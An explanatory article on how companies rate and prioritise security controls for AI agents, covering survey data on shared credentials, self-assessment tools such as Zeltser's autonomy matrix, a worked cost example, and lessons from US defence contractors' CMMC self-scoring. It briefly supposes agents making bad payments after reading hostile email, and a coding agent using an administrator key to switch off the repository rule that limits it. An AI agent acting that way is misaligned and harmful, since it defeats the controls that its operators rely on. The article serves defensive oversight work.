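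VentureBeat made a comparison of this kind in June. Among organisations where any agents shared credentials, 47 of 74 (63.5%) had an incident or near miss in the past year. Where every agent had its own limited identity, 9 of 22 (40.9%) did. VentureBeat calls this an association, but says the 23-point difference "suggests significance". Because the second group is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 46 points. If two more of the 22 organisations had reported an incident or near miss, the difference would have been less than 14 points.

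Company size could account for some of the difference. Among companies with over 1,000 employees, 63% had an incident or near miss, compared with 49% of smaller ones. Large companies probably run more agents, which gives them more opportunities to share a credential and to have an incident. VentureBeat found the difference mainly among mid-sized companies, so size alone is unlikely to explain it. But mid-sized companies may also differ from one another in how many agents they run and how careful they are in other ways.

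Differences in detection can hide a control's benefit in survey results, or even make the control look harmful. Suppose 50 of 100 companies with good controls and logs have an incident and 90% of those notice it, so 45 report one. Of another 100 companies with poor controls and logs, 70 have an incident but only half of those notice it, so 35 report one. The survey would show more incidents among the better-protected companies. The same problem affects the survey for Token Security, in which 68% of respondents had high confidence in their visibility but 82% had discovered unapproved agents. A company that looks carefully is more likely to find such agents.

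Near misses make this worse, because a company can report one only if something caught it. An enforced control might turn ten harmful actions into ten blocked attempts, preventing all the harm but leaving the combined count unchanged. In VentureBeat's June survey, near misses made up two-thirds of the total. Separate identities also make it easier to tell which agent did what, so companies that use them may notice more incidents, and the true benefit could then be larger than 23 points.

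Incidents also lead companies to change their controls. In June, 42.1% of affected organisations planned to add or replace security tools for agents within 90 days, compared with 14.0% of the others. A company that gave every agent its own identity after a breach would appear in the survey as a well-controlled company that had an incident. This may help explain why, in the later VentureBeat survey, companies that had experienced incidents rated their security tools more highly. They may have recently bought better tools, or the tools may have caught the near misses.

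To separate these effects, a company could log all its agents the same way and limit the credentials of a randomly chosen half to what their tasks require. It would then have to compare the out-of-scope actions each half completed, because the extra limits would add blocked attempts to only one half's logs.

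## Using a self-assessment to decide which controls come first

A company that has rated its agents still has to choose which controls to pay for first. The order depends on whether it wants to raise its scores or reduce the harm its agents could do. The ratings may also be wrong.

### From answers to a work plan

A self-assessment starts with an inventory, because nobody can rate an agent they don't know about. The SANS Institute asks whether an organisation can list every AI system and agent with its owner, the classification of its data and its approved use. OpenAI's checklist for security chiefs also covers which systems and data each agent can reach and what actions it can take, and it includes agents still in a pilot. The extra entries matter later because an approved use such as "processes invoices" doesn't show whether the agent can also change a vendor's bank details.

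The company then rates its agents or its whole programme and chooses a target. According to the SANS Institute, the right target depends on how an organisation uses AI, its industry, the regulations it faces and the risk it will tolerate. A bank whose agents move money might aim for a 4 on agent credentials, while a design studio whose agents suggest captions could reasonably stop at a 2.

Comparing the ratings with the target gives a list of gaps, but the size of a gap is a poor guide to its importance. The levels are ordinal, so a two-level gap in staff training is not necessarily worse than a one-level gap in agent credentials. OpenAI instead recommends setting priorities by each deployment's effective blast radius, including how hard the effects would be to reverse.

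Each item on the resulting list needs an owner who can get the change made. The company should repeat the rating when an agent's access, autonomy or environment changes. Zeltser (2026), in *The Security Autonomy Matrix*, adds a change of model to these triggers, because an agent that earned its permissions under one model may behave differently under the next.

### Four tools and what they return

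Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* is the quickest way to review a single agent. It has seven yes-or-no questions about the agent's identity and access, its logs, human oversight, the model's built-in resistance to attack, limits on tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing against prompt injection. The report it produces lists two risks, rogue actions and disclosure of sensitive data, and sorts the seven safeguards into those in place and those that "need consideration". It doesn't include a maturity level or an order of priority.

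This is enough to start a discussion, as Google intends, but it leaves the user with the hardest choice, which is what to fix first. If an invoice agent had neither narrow credentials nor input screening, the assessment would put both on the same list, even though only narrow credentials would limit the agent's payments regardless of the model's output. A yes answer also doesn't show how well something was done. A company could truthfully say that it has tested an agent against prompt injection after trying one attack.

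Zeltser's matrix starts from permissions, in a table with one row for each workflow where an agent's mistakes would be serious or hard to reverse. Each row records how independently the agent may act, who answers for it, where a person can intervene, what harm remains possible, and when the decision comes up for review. Zeltser wrote it for security teams' own agents but says the same columns work for an agent that pays invoices.

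The matrix sets autonomy separately for five kinds of action: reading, writing, sending, spending and deleting. At L0 a person does all the work, and at L1 the agent only advises. At L2 a person approves each action, at L3 the agent acts alone within stated limits, and at L4 it acts alone and people audit the results. In one of Zeltser's invented examples, an agent cleans up old firewall rules. It may switch off a rule unused for 90 days, because an engineer can switch it back on, but an engineer must approve every permanent removal.

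Zeltser classes an action as a deletion if the agent cannot undo all of it in the same system with the authority it already has. Quarantining a suspicious file is therefore a deletion, because recovering the file depends on a saved copy that the security product erases after some days. If teams could reclassify an action because a backup existed, the table would understate the agent's powers if the backup failed, so the rule is useful even though it seems strict for such a routine action.

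Every row has an expiry date. If nobody renews the row, any permission above L2 drops to L2, and a person has to approve each action. Zeltser wants the inconvenience to push the owner into a decision, although the extra approvals could also cause consent fatigue.

The matrix is a written policy until software enforces it, and Zeltser warns that few products can hold one kind of action for approval while letting another run. The company should configure its tools to match each row where it can, add a manual check where it can't, and lower the permission if neither works. Once the company has filled in the matrix, every row whose limits no software enforces marks a missing control.

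| Tool | What the company provides | What it gets back | Basis for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANS Institute | 15 scores for its programme | A stage and guidance on priorities | Pillar weights for its industry |
| Google | Seven yes-or-no answers about an agent | Two risks and a list of safeguards | None |
| OpenAI | An inventory and a review of each deployment | A view of which agents are ready for wider use | Effective blast radius |
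| Zeltser | One row for each workflow | A record of permissions, owners and expiry dates | Blast radius and reversibility |

### Three agents and money for two controls

Suppose a company has three agents. The first answers staff questions about leave from the company handbook. The second reads suppliers' emails and pays approved suppliers up to $5,000 at a time. The third writes code and can merge it, which sends it straight to customers. The company rates three controls for each agent from 0 to 5 and estimates the most harm the agent could do before a person next makes a decision. All the figures are invented.

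| Agent | Identity | Logging | Limits on actions | Largest harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handbook agent | 1 | 0 | 3 | $2,000 |
| Invoice agent | 3 | 3 | 2 | $100,000 |
| Coding agent | 4 | 3 | 2 | $1,000,000 |

The $100,000 assumes that the invoice agent could make 20 bad payments before the accounts team reviews the day's work.

A company that raises the lowest score first would spend its money on the handbook agent. It would add logging, raising that rating from 0 to 3, and give the agent its own credential, raising identity from 1 to 3. A company that reduces the largest blast radius first would add a repository rule that refuses merges by the coding agent, then make the payment system refuse any invoice without a matching purchase order. Each change raises a rating from 2 to 4. Suppose that, with these limits, the coding agent can at worst waste $1,000 of a developer's time, and the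 invoice agent can at worst make one wrong payment of $5,000.

| Plan | Lowest rating | Average rating | Largest harms added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 2.3 | $1,102,000 |
| Lowest score first | 2 | 2.9 | $1,102,000 |
| Largest blast radius first | 0 | 2.8 | $8,000 |

The first plan does better on both the lowest and the average rating but leaves the possible harm unchanged. A manager whose performance review depends on the maturity score has a reason to choose this plan. The scores are misleading here because they measure how good each control is but not how much damage it prevents.

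A low score can still be a useful warning. Poor ratings for identity or inventory often mean the company doesn't yet know an agent's blast radius, which justifies a quick investigation before anyone relies on the estimates of harm. Suppose the company investigates and finds that the handbook agent's shared credential also opens the payroll database, and that a leak of everyone's salaries would cost $300,000. The separate credential would then come second under either rule, ahead of the purchase-order check.

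Ranking by blast radius also ignores how likely the harm is. If the coding agent reads only code written by staff, a disastrous merge might have a 1% chance of happening in a year, for an expected loss of $10,000. The invoice agent reads email from strangers, and a day of bad payments might have a 50% chance, for an expected loss of $50,000. If the budget covered only one control, the purchase-order check would come first.

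These probabilities are much harder to estimate than the harms, because failure rates in model tests vary widely between scenarios. An average also understates a loss that could close the company. A rougher method is to rank agents by blast radius and, where two are close, start with the one that reads text from outsiders. The order also depends on cost. If the repository rule is a setting that takes an afternoon, the company can add it at once and keep its budget for something else.

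In Zeltser's matrix, merging would then stay at L2 or below. The invoice agent's spending would normally stay there too, because Zeltser advises against letting an agent take costly actions on its own after it has read untrusted text. He allows an exception if the company tightens the limits on the action. The purchase-order check does this, so payments with a matching order could run at L3.

### What companies have done with a scale

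For *Agentic AI in Industry* (2026), Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies and placed each company on a six-level scale. Level 0 is personal use of AI tools that the company does not provide, and Level 5 is software that agents monitor and repair by themselves. Seven companies were at Level 1, where staff use AI assistants. Four were at Level 2, where agents have a bounded task such as reviewing code, and one was at Level 3, where several agents divide up the work under human direction.

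The scale measures how much software work a company hands to agents, so a higher level doesn't mean better security. If anything, the Level 3 company needs stronger containment than the others. The researchers assigned each company's level themselves, based on the most advanced practice it reported in production. They used the levels to choose interview questions and compare companies.

The interviews still show what leads companies to adopt controls. All four Level 2 companies required a person to verify agents' work, and one company in a safety-regulated industry required two people to evaluate each code review. Another ran its models on its own sandboxed systems to protect confidential code, although those models were less capable than the large cloud-hosted ones. Participants attributed these choices to regulation, confidentiality and the difficulty of checking what agents produce. The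 study does not report any company choosing a control because of its maturity level.

Four companies had experimental agents more advanced than anything they used in production. One company could not use its risk-assessment agents for safety work because it could not document the limits of their behaviour. Holding an agent back until someone can check its output reduces its blast radius, and these companies did this without a security score.

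One company said its code-review agents had cut the time to fix a bug from days or weeks to hours, but the study gives no comparable figure for the benefit of being rated. The evidence is also self-reported. Four large companies were each represented by one person, and recruitment through professional networks favoured people who already knew about AI.

A company's account of using a self-assessment would be evidence of benefit if the company measured the same thing before and after acting on the results. For example, it could attempt the same forbidden actions with each agent's credential in January and June and count how many succeeded each time. A higher maturity score in June would not be enough, because the staff who made the changes may also have given the ratings. Naik and colleagues found evidence-weighted scoring for agents only in industry tools, including the SANS Institute's,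 and none of those tools had peer-reviewed validation.

### When US defence contractors scored themselves

Defence contracting has a longer record of self-assessment, though for conventional cybersecurity. The US Defense Department relies on about 200,000 companies, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from GAO, the congressional audit office. Companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements from a NIST standard. They report a score between −203 and 110, and for years the department largely accepted these scores without verifying them.

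In 2019 the department's Inspector General found that contractors did not consistently implement the requirements. That year the department announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) to move away from a "self-attestation" model (Federal Register, 2024). The revised programme has three levels and requires stronger proof for more sensitive information. Companies at Level 1 assess themselves every year against 15 basic requirements. Level 2 covers all 110 requirements, and companies with defence-related information need an assessment by an accredited outside assessor every three years. At Level 3, government assessors check 24 further requirements.

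One contractor's scores show how wrong a self-assessment can be. Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement With Defense Contractor* (2026) reports that LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021 and that government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024. The difference is 280 points on a scale that spans 313. Changes over the 28 months between the two scores could explain some of it, but hardly all of it. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* describes the gap as among the largest in public enforcement actions over cybersecurity, so it is no guide to the typical error.

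The closest official figure for contractors in general comes from John Ellis of the Defense Contract Management Agency, which carries out the government's assessments. PubKGroup reports that he said only 25% of the companies the agency had assessed over several years complied with the standard. The other 75% had not necessarily lied, because a contractor that honestly reported a score of 80 would also have failed to comply. The agency may also have chosen to assess companies it was already worried about. Measuring overstatement would require both the self-reported and government-assessed scores for a random sample of contractors.

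Other figures suggest that many contractors do admit to gaps. Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that contractors gave themselves an average score of 51 in a survey by CyberSheath, which sells compliance services. The share who were highly confident in their self-assessed readiness fell from 94% in 2024 to 89% in 2025 and 65% in 2026. The prospect of outside assessment may have made them more realistic, but the drop could also reflect changes in who answered.

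Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. MeriTalk reports that in a survey by the software company Kiteworks, contractors who were "very confident" that they understood a recent change to CMMC averaged 2.48 out of 4 on questions about it, the same as those who were "somewhat confident".

On 13 July 2026 the department halted the phase that would have made outside assessments mandatory for many contractors from November, after suppliers complained of high costs and long waits, according to Reuters' *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026). Self-assessments continue, as do government assessments of selected companies, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). In September the department told its contracting officers to remove the outside assessments from existing contracts.

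The department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, defended the review by saying that "Compliance doesn't equal security" (MeriTalk, *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*). She described compliance as a check at one point in time. That is a fair criticism of any assessment, but it applies at least as much to the self-assessments that remain.

A company that rates its agents privately has less reason to exaggerate than a contractor whose score can affect whether it wins work. The company can still make honest mistakes, such as giving itself credit for a control that only some teams have.

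### Evidence, sampling and outside tests

The easiest remedy is to record how the company knows each rating. According to the consultancy ITG, the Defense Department's scoring method assigns low confidence to a contractor's self-assessment and higher confidence to more thorough reviews. Naik and colleagues similarly discount ratings that rest on documents. A company with three agents could add one column that marks each rating as "handbook", "setting seen" or "tested". The time needed to collect the evidence grows quickly with the number of agents.

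Sampling reduces that work. Zeltser suggests regularly comparing some rows of the matrix with the actual settings in the company's tools, and tracking how long any mismatch lasts. If a company has overstated the ratings of ten of its 40 agents, an assessor who checks eight agents at random has about a 92% chance of picking at least one of the ten. If only two ratings are overstated, the chance falls to about 36%. A sample can reveal widespread overstatement, but it can easily miss a single overstated rating, even for an agent that could bankrupt the company. Checking every agent with a large blast radius and sampling the rest makes more sense.

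Outside assessors have less reason to be generous, and they notice things that insiders miss. MeriTalk reports on a study of defence contractors in which 63% of those that had undergone an outside assessment said they passed at the first attempt. Almost all (97%) had paid for help to prepare, so presumably most of those that failed the first time had too.

The cost of outside assessment helped cause the suspension. The department had estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type. The Small Business Administration later put the total at about $593,800 per certification for a small company that needs an outside assessor and $388,600 for one that may assess itself. These higher figures probably include the cost of meeting the requirements as well as the cost of checking them. If the two groups of companies are otherwise similar, a company would still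 bear about two-thirds of the cost without an outside assessor.

Assessors were also scarce. IBTimes UK's *Pentagon CMMC Pause Explained* (2026) reports about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 small contractors. With an assessment every three years, each assessor would have had to complete about 400 a year. GAO had already criticised the department for failing to document how it would cope with a shortage.

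An outsider's approval does not guarantee a competent check either. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) warned that unqualified assessors could leave sensitive information unprotected. It concluded that the department had not effectively implemented its procedures for ensuring that assessment firms were eligible, according to Reuters' *DoD audit flags weaknesses in cybersecurity certification vetting, heightening compliance risks* (2026).

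Testing one agent is a much smaller job than certifying a whole company against 110 requirements, and an organisation's own staff can do much of it. The testers should not be the people who configured the agent. Hiring an outside firm is easier to justify when the agent could cause a very large loss or when a customer or regulator will rely on the result.

These costs are a good reason to start with a self-assessment. A ten-minute questionnaire can reveal that nobody has an inventory or knows who owns an agent, though it can't establish that a control works. Teams are also more reliable when they report gaps than when they report strengths. A team that gives itself a 0 for logging is probably right, unless it is understating its score to get a bigger budget, so the company can start work without paying anyone to confirm the gap.

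High ratings deserve more suspicion, particularly where a large loss depends on them. In the worked case, the company rated the coding agent's identity at 4 and spent nothing on it. If the agent holds an administrator's key, it can switch off the new repository rule, and the possible loss returns to $1,000,000. The company should check the agent's credential before buying anything.
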